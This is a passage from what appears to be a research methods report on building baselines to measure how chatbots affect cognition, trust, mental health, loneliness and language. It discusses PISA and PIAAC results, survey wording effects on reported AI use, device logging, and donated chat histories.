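Most of these results are short-term. Liu and colleagues tested people minutes after about a quarter of an hour's work, so they can't say whether the loss would have lasted even a few hours. A longer-term result in Fan's review comes from Barcaui, who gave 120 students a surprise test after 45 days and found that those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower. These findings don't show that a population is getting better or worse at thinking, but they do justify measuring unaided performance, willingness to keep trying and the ability to learn something new, with tests that can detect improvement as well as decline.

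### Tests that populations already take

| Test | Who takes it | What it covers | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISA | 15-year-olds in school | Reading, mathematics, science | 2022 and 2025, then 2029 |
| PIAAC | Adults aged 16 to 65 | Literacy, numeracy, problem solving | First round from 2011–12, second in 2022–23 |
| US Health and Retirement Study | Adults over 50 | Word recall, simple mental arithmetic | Every two years since the 1990s |

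The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, runs the first two. PIAAC, its Survey of Adult Skills, may be the best cognitive baseline available for adults. About 160,000 people in 31 countries and economies took the second round between September 2022 and the summer of 2023, usually at home on a tablet with an interviewer present. ChatGPT was released partway through, but few participants can have used it for long before taking the survey. Literacy had already stagnated or fallen in most countries since the first round, so a further fall in the next round would not by itself show that AI was responsible. PIAAC's weakness is that it is run only about once a decade.

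PISA is more frequent, and its 2022 and 2025 rounds happen to fall on either side of the arrival of chatbots, since schools ran the 2022 round mostly in the spring. The 2025 round was the largest so far, with 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies (OECD, 2026). OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports that, on average across OECD countries, reading scores fell by 14 points between the two rounds and mathematics scores by 9, while science scores did not change. For comparison, students typically gain about 20 points in a year of school.

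A longer series makes those falls look less like an effect of chatbots. Reading scores peaked around 2012. OECD's *Foreword* to the results puts the fall from 2018 to 2025 at 25 points. Scores fell 14 points between 2022 and 2025, so roughly 11 points were lost by 2022, before any pupil could use ChatGPT. At that pace, scores would have fallen about another 8 points by 2025 anyway. That leaves about 6 of the 14 points to explain, less than a third of a school year, and even this rough estimate is doubtful because the pandemic disrupted the years used to set the pace. A researcher with only the 2022 and 2025 scores could not have estimated how much of the 14-point fall continued an earlier decline.

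PISA 2025 was also the first round to ask about AI use, which OECD's *Student school life and beyond* treats as a new measure, so there are no earlier answers to compare. The missing baseline matters less than it did for social media, because almost no pupils used chatbots in spring 2022. The bigger limitation is that PISA tests different pupils each time, so nobody knows what the heavy users of 2025 would have scored before they started using AI.

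The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that students who did not use AI for tasks such as summarising or drafting scored about 20 points higher in science than those who did. Students who used it weekly to help them learn did about as well as non-users. Hong (2026), in *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down*, writes that PISA found that AI "has led to" a decline in skills, but then quotes the OECD's caution that these relationships "do not necessarily imply a negative impact". The score gap may exist because struggling students turn to AI more.

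PISA measures persistence through self-reports and, much more reliably, through behaviour. Some questions about curiosity and perseverance appeared in both 2022 and 2025, and OECD's *Multidimensional student learning in PISA 2025* shows that the answers got worse in most education systems. But a pupil who says "I give up easily" is reporting how they see themselves, and may be comparing themselves with classmates who have changed too. In the behavioural data, the share of "hasty reading", in which students read quickly and get the answer wrong, nearly doubled to 9% between 2018 and 2025. Hasty reading is close to what Liu and colleagues measured with their skip button. The pandemic and the arrival of ChatGPT both fall in this period, so the 2022 figure is needed to show how much of the rise came before ChatGPT. PIAAC could provide a similar measure for adults, because OECD has released computer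 logs from the first round that show how long people worked on each question.

Scores from a single country can need extra care. Chalkbeat's *PISA results 2025 show US gaining as other countries decline* (2026) reports that too few American schools responded for the OECD to rule out bias in the US results, or to tell which direction any bias would run. K-12 Dive notes that PISA has moved from a three-year to a four-year cycle, so the next chance to check is 2029.

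The ageing studies test the same people every two years, which neither OECD survey does. In a typical task, an interviewer reads out ten words and asks people to recall them a few minutes later. These tests are good at detecting dementia, but AI use is less likely to affect the results because few people use chatbots to remember short lists of words. None of the three programmes measures how well people learn a new skill. A panel could add a short task in which people learn an unfamiliar rule and apply it a week later, but it would have to start now to provide a baseline.

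### Whether AI was available during the test

A mathematics score from 2021 reflects a person's own ability, perhaps with help from a calculator, but if the person retakes the test at home in 2026, the score may reflect a chatbot's ability instead. Unless researchers record the test conditions, they could mistake a fall in the person's ability for a rise.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) compared word problems with graph problems on ALEKS, an online mathematics platform used in American schools and colleges. Students can paste the word problems into a chatbot, whereas the graph problems require them to move things around on the screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent studying word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31% among high school students and did not detectably change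 among fifth-graders.

The researchers then looked at questions that ALEKS had assigned at random in its college placement test. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem, again relative to graph problems, fell by 25% when a supervisor was watching and rose by 85% when nobody was.

Suppose 60% of students would have answered a question correctly before ChatGPT. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If the odds fall by 25%, to 1.125, 53% answer correctly. If they rise by 85%, to about 2.8, 74% do. Students with the same abilities would therefore appear to decline by 7 points if their college tested only in an exam hall, and to improve by 14 points if it tested only at home.

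The size of the supervised decline is uncertain. The estimate is based on 6,698 answers, and its confidence interval runs from a 2% to a 44% fall in the odds. Rismanchian and colleagues also had no direct record of who used AI, and four of the five work for the company that owns ALEKS. But it is hard to think of anything other than AI use that would move results on the same kind of question in opposite directions depending on whether anyone was supervising.

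For every cognitive test in a baseline, researchers should record whether AI was allowed, whether anyone was supervising and whether the person used AI anyway. This is especially important for studies moving from interviewers to web forms to save money. The Health and Retirement Study began offering web interviews in 2018, and even without AI, it is easy to cheat on an unsupervised memory test by taking notes.

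Banning AI from every test would also miss how well people perform with it, which matters because most people will have it at work. Fan proposes measuring performance with AI separately from unaided ability, and testing unaided ability before and after a period of AI use, with a delay and with problems the person hasn't seen. Ideally, the same people would do one set of problems with AI and a matched set without it. If the first score rises while the second falls, they have become both more productive and more dependent, and averaging the two scores would mostly hide both changes.

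### Trust in people, institutions and AI

"Trust" covers at least three outcomes: trust in strangers, in the news and in chatbots. AI could move them in different directions. Someone fooled by a cloned voice may trust strangers less. A reader who can no longer tell real photographs from generated ones may stop following the news, or may return to an established newspaper because it checks its pictures. Either person may come to rely on a chatbot more than on strangers or the news.

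Trust in other people has the longest data series. Since 1972, the General Social Survey, run by NORC at the University of Chicago, has asked Americans whether most people can be trusted or whether you "can't be too careful". The World Values Survey has asked much the same question in many countries since 1981. The share of Americans who chose trust fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018, so any effect of AI would come on top of a decline that began long before. The question is also insensitive, because it has only two main answers and a person can become much warier without changing theirs. Since 2002, the European Social Survey has used a scale from 0 to 10, which can detect smaller shifts.

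The General Social Survey has asked since 1973 how much confidence people have in those who run the press, medicine, the scientific community and other institutions. Gallup has asked about trust in the mass media since 1972. The Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford has asked people in a growing list of countries since 2015 whether they trust most news most of the time. It makes sense to track confidence in each institution separately. Chatbots give medical advice and summarise the news, so they could affect confidence in doctors and journalists directly, but confidence in the army, for example, only indirectly. If confidence in all of them fell together, general disillusionment with institutions would be a better explanation than AI.

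Trust in AI itself has the shortest history, but one study has an early baseline. For *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,514 Swiss adults in January and February 2022, when hardly anyone outside the field had talked to a language model. They put the same core questions to 1,488 others in July and August 2023. The share who found AI "not acceptable at all" in decisions rose from 23% to 30%, and the share who wanted humans alone to decide rose from 18% to 26%. Acceptance fell significantly in four of the seven situations the surveys described. The gaps between men and women, between education levels and between language regions widened.

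A survey that began in 2023 would have recorded the lower level of acceptance as its baseline. Baumann and colleagues also defined AI for respondents in both years, which many polls don't do. They described it as software that learns from data and then makes decisions or predictions, and their examples included Alexa, Siri and self-driving cars. This kept the stated definition the same across the two surveys, although respondents in 2023 could still have been thinking of ChatGPT.

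ChatGPT may not be the only cause, since those 17 months also brought heavy news coverage of AI. The samples matched the population on quotas for age, gender and language region, but were not probability samples. About 35% of those who began the first survey dropped out or failed an attention check, compared with 28% in the second, so the remaining respondents may differ between the surveys, at least in patience. US polling moved the same way at about the same time, with Pew Research Center finding 38% of adults more concerned than excited about AI in December 2022 and 52% the following August. This makes it less likely that the shift was caused by something unusual about the Swiss samples.

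Baumann and colleagues distinguish acceptance from trust. People may accept AI in a decision they don't care about without trusting it, and many people trust a chatbot's answer about a rash while objecting to AI in hospitals. A behavioural measure would help. Researchers could show people wrong advice, attribute it at random to an AI, a doctor or a stranger, and record how many follow it. There are no earlier data for this measure, but its meaning should change less over time than that of a question about "AI".

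### Depression, anxiety, loneliness and rare crises

The standard mental health questionnaires meet the first two criteria better than almost any measure of cognition or trust. Clinicians and survey offices around the world use them, mostly with identical wording.

| Measure | What it records | Data from before November 2022 | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | Nine symptoms of depression in the past two weeks, scored 0 to 27 | US national health examinations since 2005 | Loneliness, mania, delusions, reliance on a chatbot |
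| GAD-7 | Seven symptoms of anxiety in the past two weeks, scored 0 to 21 | US National Health Interview Survey, 2019 and 2022 | What the person is anxious about |
| Three-item UCLA loneliness scale | How often people lack companionship or feel left out or isolated, scored 3 to 9 | Ageing studies in the US and England since the 2000s | Whether the companionship is human |
| Health-service records | Diagnoses, visits, prescriptions | Decades, in many countries | People who never seek care, and usually any role of AI |

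In the National Health Interview Survey, the share of US adults with symptoms of anxiety on the GAD-7 rose from 15.6% in 2019 to 18.2% in 2022. The share with symptoms of depression, measured by a version of the PHQ-9 without its question about suicidal thoughts, rose from 18.5% to 21.4%. Nearly all of the 2022 interviews took place before ChatGPT came out, so a comparison of 2019 with 2026 would count that earlier rise as part of the AI era.

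Both questionnaires detect harm better than benefit in the general population. Most people score below 5 on the PHQ-9, so if a chatbot made an already cheerful person slightly more cheerful, their score would not change. A question on life satisfaction, which many surveys have included for decades, can measure differences among people who are already doing well.

Loneliness is the outcome AI use could affect most directly, because some people use chatbots for company. The trial evidence is thin so far. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues had 981 people use a ChatGPT-like assistant for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. None of these conditions made a difference on average. People who used the assistant more had worse outcomes, but they chose how much to use it,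 and lonelier people may have chosen to use it more. The trial supports including loneliness and emotional dependence in a baseline, but it does not yet give reason to expect them to rise.

None of the three questionnaires would detect the cases reported in the news, in which a person becomes convinced over weeks of conversation that they have made a world-changing discovery or that the chatbot is a god. Somebody in that state may feel wonderful and score only 2 on the PHQ-9. Some surveys do ask about unusual beliefs. England's Adult Psychiatric Morbidity Survey, for example, has screened adults for psychosis in rounds from 1993 to 2023–24. But a panel of 5,000 people would contain only one or two new cases of psychosis a year, so surveys are unsuitable for measuring severe cases.

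Health-service records cover enough people, and clinicians' written notes contain more information than the diagnostic codes. Psychiatrists at Aarhus University in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients for mentions of chatbots and found a few dozen whose use appeared to have harmed them, in some cases apparently by reinforcing a delusion. That count will probably grow even if such harm doesn't become more common, because psychiatrists who have read about these cases will ask more patients about chatbots. The 2011 screening advice created the same problem for records of teenage distress. A hospital that starts asking every new patient with psychosis about AI use, in the same words, would have a usable series within a year or two. For the years before 2022, the total number of first episodes of psychosis is a safer baseline than any count that depends on what clinicians chose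 to ask.

### When the same words change their meaning

Keeping a question's wording fixed does not keep its meaning fixed. Psychologists call the property they need measurement invariance: two people with the same underlying level of loneliness, asked in different years, should on average give the same answer. A simple model of each question makes this precise:

*answer = starting level + weight × loneliness + error*

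A question's starting level is the expected answer from someone whose loneliness equals the first-year average, and its weight is how strongly the answer changes with loneliness. Researchers can compare average scores between years only if each question's starting level and weight have stayed the same.

The loneliness scale shows how this can go wrong. It has three questions, each answered from 1 (hardly ever) to 3 (often). Suppose the average answer to each was 1.6 in 2021, for a total of 4.8. By 2030 people see less of one another, which would raise each average by 0.1 and the total to 5.1. But 30% of people now have a companion chatbot, and when asked how often they lack companionship, each of them answers one point lower than they otherwise would have. This lowers the average for that question from 1.7 to 1.4, so the total is still 4.8 and the survey office reports no change in loneliness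 since 2021.

Whether that report is wrong depends on what the scale was meant to measure. If loneliness is a feeling, the people with chatbots may be telling the truth, and the chatbots have done some good. If the scale was meant to find people cut off from other people, it no longer works for nearly a third of the population. The old answers can't settle this, because in 2021 nobody needed to distinguish feeling lonely from lacking human company. A survey can start doing so now by keeping the old question and adding one about companionship from other people.

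Statistical tests for invariance would detect a problem in this example, because one answer fell while the other two rose. But the tests compare questions only with each other, which limits what they can detect. If two of the three questions changed in meaning, the third could look like the one that had changed. If all three changed together, as they would if people became generally more willing to admit to loneliness, the tests would find no problem.

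Researchers can check whether people's standards for a word like "lonely" have changed by asking them to rate somebody else. They describe a fictional woman who eats alone most evenings and phones her sister on Sundays, and ask how lonely she is. If people rate the same woman as less lonely in 2030 than in 2026, their standards have moved, and researchers can correct people's ratings of their own loneliness. The political scientist Gary King and colleagues proposed these anchoring vignettes in 2004 for comparisons between countries. A cheaper precaution is to ask a few hundred respondents today what they had in mind when they answered, and keep the replies, because people may come to read the same questions differently. For example, they may come to include online accounts that might not be people when asked whether "most people can be trusted", or take "the news" to mean whatever a chatbot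 said about it.

### Text and speech from before November 2022

Some outcomes do not require a baseline survey because people left a large record of how they wrote and talked before ChatGPT, in podcasts, lectures, parliamentary debates, school essays and scientific papers. Researchers can use this record to study new questions decades later.

Vocabulary is the easiest thing to trace because chatbots overuse certain words. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak and colleagues (2025) adapted a method used to study excess deaths. Using more than 15 million biomedical abstracts, they projected how often each word should have appeared in 2024 from its earlier frequency, then looked for words that appeared far more often. From the surplus of words such as "delves", they estimated that language models had processed at least 13.5% of that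 year's abstracts. This measures only which text was processed by a chatbot, and a scientist who uses one to polish an abstract may think and talk exactly as before.

Speech comes closer to showing whether people's own vocabulary has changed. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura et al., 2024) analysed about 740,000 hours of academic talks on YouTube and podcast conversations. Words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, including "delve" and "meticulous", became abruptly more common after its release. Some speakers may have been reading chatbot-written scripts, so *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) analysed only unscripted conversation, using 22 million words from science and technology podcasts. Chatbot-associated words still became moderately more common, while their ordinary synonyms showed no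 consistent change.

So people have probably picked up some words from chatbots, at least those who talk about science and technology for a living. They could have done so without using a chatbot, by learning the words from colleagues or from reading. Vocabulary is therefore a decent indicator of how far AI's influence has spread, including to non-users, but a poor measure of whether anyone is better or worse off. It will also become a less useful indicator when speakers start avoiding words that make them sound like a machine, or when AI companies train their models to stop favoring those words.

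Archives may be more valuable for measuring how much people differ from one another. *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025) reviews an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which people wrote short stories with or without ideas from AI. The stories written with AI ideas were individually more creative, but also more alike. A test that scores one person at a time would detect the gain in creativity but not the loss of variety. To detect that loss, researchers need many people's answers to the same prompt, from before and after AI came into wide use. Exam boards have essays that pupils wrote by hand, under supervision, on a set question. If pupils' arguments on comparable questions are more alike in 2028 than they were in 2019, that would be evidence about how pupils think without a chatbot.

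Most other collections of recent writing mix human and machine text, and separating the two is getting harder. Robyn Speer, who maintained wordfreq, a widely used database of word frequencies, announced in 2024 that its data would stop at 2021 because generated text had polluted its sources. Live speech and supervised writing avoid this problem. The people in the archives are not a probability sample, so researchers should follow the same podcasts or the same exam over time instead of comparing whatever is online each year.

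Archivists should keep the original recordings as well as the transcripts. Transcription software improves every year, and each version makes different mistakes, so transcripts from 2019 and 2029 may differ even where people's speech has not changed. With the audio, researchers can transcribe the recordings from both years using the same program.

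## Recording how much AI people use, and for what

Outcome scores can show that people have changed, but to connect the change with AI, researchers also need to know who used it, how much and for what. The answers depend heavily on how the questions are asked. In one recent survey of pupils in England, 2.7% had used AI for mental health support in the past year, compared with 25% in another that covered England and Wales.

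### How the question changes the answer

Researchers at RAND, a US research institute, reported on two surveys of young Americans, the first in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) and the second in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026). The lower British figure comes from OxWell, a school survey analysed in *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026). The higher one comes from the Youth Endowment Fund, a charity, in *AI and Teenagers*.

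| Survey | Participants | Date | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McBain and colleagues, first survey | 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 | February–March 2025 | Ever sought advice or help from generative AI when sad, angry or nervous | 13.1% |
| McBain and colleagues, second survey | 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 | November 2025 | Ever asked an AI chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
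| Okechukwu and colleagues | 24,132 pupils in England, mostly aged 11 to 18 | February–May 2025 | Used an AI platform for mental health support in the past year | 2.7% |
| Youth Endowment Fund | Nearly 11,000 people aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales | Published December 2025 | Used an AI chatbot for mental health support in the past year | 25% |

Some of the American rise from 13% to 19% is probably rapid growth, but some may come from changes to the question. The surveys were only eight or nine months apart. (The second paper dates the first survey to 2024, but the first paper gives February and March 2025.) In that time, the researchers replaced "generative AI" with "AI chatbot", gave more examples of products, and added "stressed" to the list of feelings. A student who had asked ChatGPT how to cope with exam stress might have answered no in March and yes in November.

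The second sample was also older. After weighting, 12- to 14-year-olds made up 20% of it, compared with 30% of the first, and that age group was the least likely to have asked for such advice. Applying the first survey's age mix to the second survey's rates gives about 18%, so the age difference accounts for roughly one of the six percentage points.

The answers about frequency cast more doubt on the rise. In the first survey, 8.6% of all respondents sought advice at least once a month (65.5% of those who had sought it at all). In the second, 8.2% did (42.8% of those who had sought it). The share who regularly asked a chatbot for advice apparently did not grow, although samples of this size could miss a change of two or three percentage points. The increase was among people who asked less than once a month, and a broader question is most likely to add people like them.

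OxWell ran at almost the same time as the first American survey, so timing doesn't explain the gap between 2.7% and 13.1%. Age explains part of it, because the average OxWell pupil was 14. Among Americans aged 18 to 21 the figure was 22.2%, which implies about 8% for those aged 12 to 17. That is still about three times the OxWell figure.

Wording may explain much of the remaining difference. OxWell asked pupils where they had found mental health support and listed AI platforms among options ranging from websites to specialist services. A boy who asked ChatGPT what to say after a row with his girlfriend might answer yes to the American question but not count that conversation as mental health support. Okechukwu and colleagues suggest that this framing lowered their figure. Their pupils also came mainly from schools in Oxfordshire and Liverpool that had chosen to take part, whereas RAND used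 panels recruited by random sampling.

The Youth Endowment Fund's figure is nine times OxWell's and higher than either American one, so these surveys don't show that British teenagers use AI for support less than American ones. The Fund's participants were somewhat older than OxWell's, but a year or two of age is unlikely to produce a ninefold difference.

Survey results also depend on who chooses to answer. According to the University of Bath's *One in four students turn to AI for mental health support* (2026), a quarter of 2,020 students at the university had used AI for this purpose in the previous six months. But Waterman (2026), in *One in four students use AI for mental health support*, notes that only 9.1% of students took part. If none of the others had used AI for support, the true share would be 2.3%. That is very unlikely, but students interested in the subject were probably the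 most willing to reply.

Definitions matter just as much when researchers analyze the conversations themselves. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, used a language model to sort 620,699 ChatGPT conversations. If they counted only conversations in which a real person explicitly sought help with a psychological problem, 0.21% were about mental health. If they counted every conversation that touched on the subject, 4.90% were, which is 23 times as many. They recommend reporting crises, clinical questions and broader emotional conversations separately. A baseline should do the same, and should keep the detailed data so that later researchers can apply a different definition.

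### What official surveys plan to ask

National statistical offices have begun to agree on common questions. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technology, convened an expert group on household surveys. ITU's *Report of the EGH subgroup on measuring artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025) recommends five priorities:

- whether people use AI
- whether they are aware of it
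- how often they use it
- in which areas of life, such as education or work
- for which activities, such as generating text

The group advises against asking simply "Have you used AI?", because people aren't sure what counts. It prefers questions about concrete activities, with examples, and wants countries to test how respondents understand each question before adopting it.

ITU compared questions about AI use from nine existing surveys, which cover different periods. Eurostat asks about the past three months, the UK's Office for National Statistics about the past month, Colombia about the past year, and Austria about whether people have ever used AI tools. The comparison lists a question about how often people use AI for only two of the nine surveys, and none about when people first used AI or what it replaced.

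For research on psychological effects, the group's most consequential recommendation is to ask only about conscious use, meaning use that people know involves AI. People can't report what they didn't notice, and the restriction is reasonable for the group's main purpose of tracking adoption and gaps between social groups. But it leaves out a growing part of people's exposure to AI. A pupil could truthfully say she had not knowingly used AI all day even if she had read the AI summary above her search results, replied to a message that her friend's phone had drafted, and done her homework in an app that uses a language model to write its hints.

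Asking about conscious use can also create false trends. Suppose 60% of adults read AI summaries in both 2026 and 2030, but the share of these adults who realise the summaries are AI-written rises from half to nearly all. Reported use would almost double, from 30% to nearly 60%, although actual use had not changed. If people instead became so used to AI that they stopped noticing it, reported use could fall while actual use grew.

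Survey designers can detect some of this hidden exposure by describing the experience without calling it AI. They could ask, "The last time you searched the web, did you read the summary at the top of the page?" For schoolwork, asking the school which programs it uses and which AI features it has switched on would be more reliable. For phones, a survey could record the model and software version so that researchers could later look up which AI features the phone had.

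### A minimum set of questions

Five survey items would cover most of what later researchers need. Keeping each item's wording the same from one survey wave to the next matters more than the choice of wording.

| Item | Possible question | Why it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | On how many of the past 28 days did you use an AI chatbot, and for about how long on a typical day? | "Often" means different things to different people, and "ever" can't show a decline |
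| Purpose | Did you use it for schoolwork or paid work? For information? For fun? For company? For personal problems? (Yes or no to each) | People use the same product in very different ways |
| Product | Which products did you use, and did you type or talk? | Researchers can look up later what each product could do at the time |
| Date of first use | In which month and year did you first use a chatbot for each of these purposes? | It separates new users from those with years of exposure |
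| What it replaced | The last time you used it for this, what would you have done without it? | An hour taken from friends may not have the same effect as an hour taken from television |

A survey should ask about each purpose separately, because knowing people's main purpose tells you little about their other uses. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when describing their relationship with their favourite chatbot in their own words. Among the 237 who also donated their chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers' software classified as companionship. This is a loose measure,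 since one romantic role-play was enough to count. Even so, a question about main purpose alone would have missed many people who were partly looking for company.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the link between chatbot use and well-being depended on purpose. People who used the chatbots more intensively, as measured by a score combining time spent and emotional attachment, reported higher well-being. But those who used them mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users with the same intensity. Without a question about purpose, the researchers would have found only the first result. Neither result shows cause and effect, since unhappy people may turn to chatbots for companionship.

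Dates of first use will be rough if people rely on memory. But many chatbots keep a history, so a survey could ask people to scroll back to their oldest conversation and copy the date. This would fail for people who have deleted chats or changed accounts, and the survey should let them say so.

The question about replacement is the hardest to answer, because people have to guess what they would otherwise have done. Asking about the last occasion at least gives them something definite to think about. Inferring replacement from other answers instead can mislead. Okechukwu and colleagues found that 92.1% of pupils who had used AI for support had also found support elsewhere, and concluded that AI was supplementing other help, not replacing it. But a pupil who used to see the school counsellor every week and now goes once a term would still count among the 92.1%. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of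 AI*, a survey of US adults aged 18 to 49 from a commercial online panel, roughly a quarter of AI users said they sought human counselling less.

### What devices record

People are poor at estimating how long they spend on their phones, so researchers would like to measure it directly. Passive recording uses software on the device to log which apps a person opens or types in, so the person doesn't have to remember anything.

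*Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026) reports on app use by 6,488 Americans aged 4 to 17 whose parents had installed Aura, a commercial monitoring app. Aura can replace the phone's keyboard with its own, which lets it record when a child types into another app. Between September 2024 and April 2025, 2,072 of the children (31.9%) used a generative AI app. The share rose from 9.4% at ages 8 and 9 to 50.4% at ages 15 to 17.

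The children who used these apps did so for an average of 2.37 minutes a day, but the median was 0.18 minutes, or about 11 seconds. Including the children who never used them lowers the mean to about 0.76 minutes and the median to zero. The heaviest user averaged nearly three hours a day. Maheux and colleagues also describe a small group who used AI for more than 40 minutes a day, but that figure is three standard deviations above the mean for weekend days. The equivalent for all days is a little over 30 minutes.

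The mean is 13 times the median because a few children account for almost all the use. Three-quarters of the users typed for no more than 0.84 minutes a day. Even at the highest use consistent with the published quartiles, they would account for only 11% of the total time, so the top quarter must account for at least 88%. The heaviest user alone added 0.08 minutes to the mean, nearly half the typical user's daily time.

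A rise in average use could mean that millions of children had started using AI a little, or that a few had started using it all evening. Because these would have very different implications for public health, a baseline should report the share of people above several fixed levels, such as 1, 10 and 30 minutes a day, as well as the mean and median.

The skew also makes heavy use hard to study. In a panel of 1,000 children with the same pattern of use, no more than about 25 could average half an hour a day, because otherwise the mean for all the children, including those who never used AI, would exceed 0.76 minutes. If AI affects only heavy users, researchers would have at most about 25 children in whom to detect the effect. They can deliberately recruit more heavy users and then give each of them less weight when calculating population averages.

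The true amounts are probably higher than the logs show. The recording counted only time spent typing, so a child who typed for ten seconds and then read the answer for three minutes would be logged as using AI for ten seconds. It missed voice conversations, chatbots opened in a web browser, and AI features inside apps with another main purpose. In the logs, 45% of those aged 13 to 17 had used generative AI. In a 2025 Pew survey, which McBain and colleagues cite in their second paper, 64% of the same age group said they had used a chatbot. Some of that gap may be due to growth in use between the two studies.

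Logs also don't identify who is using the device. Among the 3,363 chatbot users whose typing Aura recorded for *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, eight were listed as one year old. Either their parents had entered the wrong birth year, or someone else in the family was using the tablet. The families in both studies had also chosen to install a monitoring app, so they may supervise their children more closely than most.

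Phone makers limit what outsiders can record. For the pilot study in *Improving the Science of Adolescent Social Media and Mental Health*, researchers had to turn away teenagers with iPhones, because Apple's system does not let outside research apps record which other apps people use. Aura's keyboard gets around this by recording typing. Commercial panels that record web browsing, such as Comscore's, can supply some of the missing data on browser use.

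Researchers can add recording of smartphone use to an existing cohort study, though so far they have done this on a small scale. *Passive Sensing of Preteens' Smartphone Use* describes a trial with 67 children from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development study. Collecting four weeks of data took an average of 34 days. Researchers would still need the conversations to know whether a child was asking ChatGPT about fractions or about her parents' divorce, because even a complete log of minutes would not show the topic.

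### Asking people to donate their chats

AI companies hold these conversations, but researchers can also get them from users. Under the European Union's data protection law, people have a right to a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them, and they may pass it on. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, collected data from 300 people this way:

1. They recruited ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and explained the risks of sharing chats.
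2. Each participant asked OpenAI for a copy of their data. It included a profile, every saved conversation with its dates and the model used, and any uploaded files.
3. The participant uploaded the conversations to the researchers' website. The researchers did not collect the profile, which contained the person's name, email address and phone number.
4. The participant answered a short survey about themselves and how they used chatbots.
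5. The researchers paid $5 for the conversations, $2 for the survey and a few dollars more for optional files.
6. A language model labelled the topic of each conversation and the role that ChatGPT played in each exchange. The researchers checked a sample by hand.

The 300 people donated about 825,000 exchanges, the earliest from December 2022. Donation is especially useful for a baseline that starts late, because someone who joins a panel in 2027 can provide a dated record of what they did with ChatGPT in 2023, which they could not reconstruct from memory.

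Karnam and colleagues found that the share of participants who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a month rose from around 40% in May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025. But the study accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so the trend leaves out anyone who tried ChatGPT and gave up. The labels are also imperfect, since the model that assigned them agreed with the human judges about ChatGPT's role only 72% of the time.

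The researchers have promised to delete the data within three years of the project's end. That protects the donors, but it also means nobody could use these conversations as a baseline in 2040. A long-running study would need consent to keep the data much longer, and fewer people might give it.

In *AI-Wrapped*, Fang, Karny and colleagues (2026) tried to make donating chats more attractive and less risky. Participants exported their 2025 chats from ChatGPT or Claude and uploaded them to a website. Software removed names and other personal details, and participants could delete anything else they didn't want to share. A language model then produced a personal report on their habits, in the style of Spotify's yearly listening summaries. The researchers kept only the resulting analysis, not the chats.

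Even so, only 82 people completed the process. Fang and colleagues write that exporting data from AI companies "ranges from cumbersome to impossible". Participants also worried about privacy and about being judged, even though the researchers would not keep their messages. The participants were not typical, as 72% were under 35 and at least two-thirds had a degree.

Keeping only summaries also limits later research. The analysis flagged 73.2% of the participants for relying too much on AI to manage their emotional and working lives. But the researchers had the software pick out three "red flags" for every participant, so even a healthy user would have received three. Without the original chats, nobody can recount using a stricter definition.

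### Who agrees to donate

People who donate their chats may differ from those who refuse, possibly in the very traits researchers want to study. Zhang and colleagues offered $20 for chat histories, five times what they paid for the survey, but only 237 of the 1,131 respondents (21%) donated any. Donors had to install a browser extension, which favoured people comfortable with computers. They could also choose which chats to share and leave out the most embarrassing ones.

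Suppose 200 people in a panel of 1,000 use chatbots mainly for company, and 10% of them donate their chats, compared with 25% of the other 800. The donors would be 20 companionship users and 200 others, so companionship users would make up 9% of the donors but 20% of the panel.

Because the whole panel answered the question about purpose, researchers can see this gap and correct for it by giving each of the 20 more weight. This works only if the 20 resemble the 180 who refused. If those who refused had talked to the chatbot about suicide and the 20 had not, reweighting the 20 would not reveal those conversations. Zhang and colleagues used a more elaborate correction, a Heckman selection model, which allows for unmeasured traits that affect both donating and well-being. It depends on assumptions about those traits that researchers can't fully test with the data.

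Researchers should therefore give everyone the same survey before asking for their chats, rather than recruit only people willing to donate them. They would then at least know how those who refused differ from those who agreed. If someone refuses, researchers could ask for only the number of conversations on each date. A program on the participant's own computer could count these and send the totals without revealing anything the person wrote.

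### What poor measurement costs

Most large surveys will have to rely on what people say about their use. The cost of this is easiest to see with a little algebra. Suppose that each person's reported use is their true use plus a random error:

*reported use = true use + error*

If the error has nothing to do with true use or with the outcome, such as a depression score, then it doesn't change how use and depression vary together. It only spreads out the reported values. A correlation is this joint variation divided by the spread of each measure, so a larger spread makes the correlation smaller. The reduction is equal to the validity of the report, meaning its correlation with true use:

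*observed correlation = true correlation × validity*

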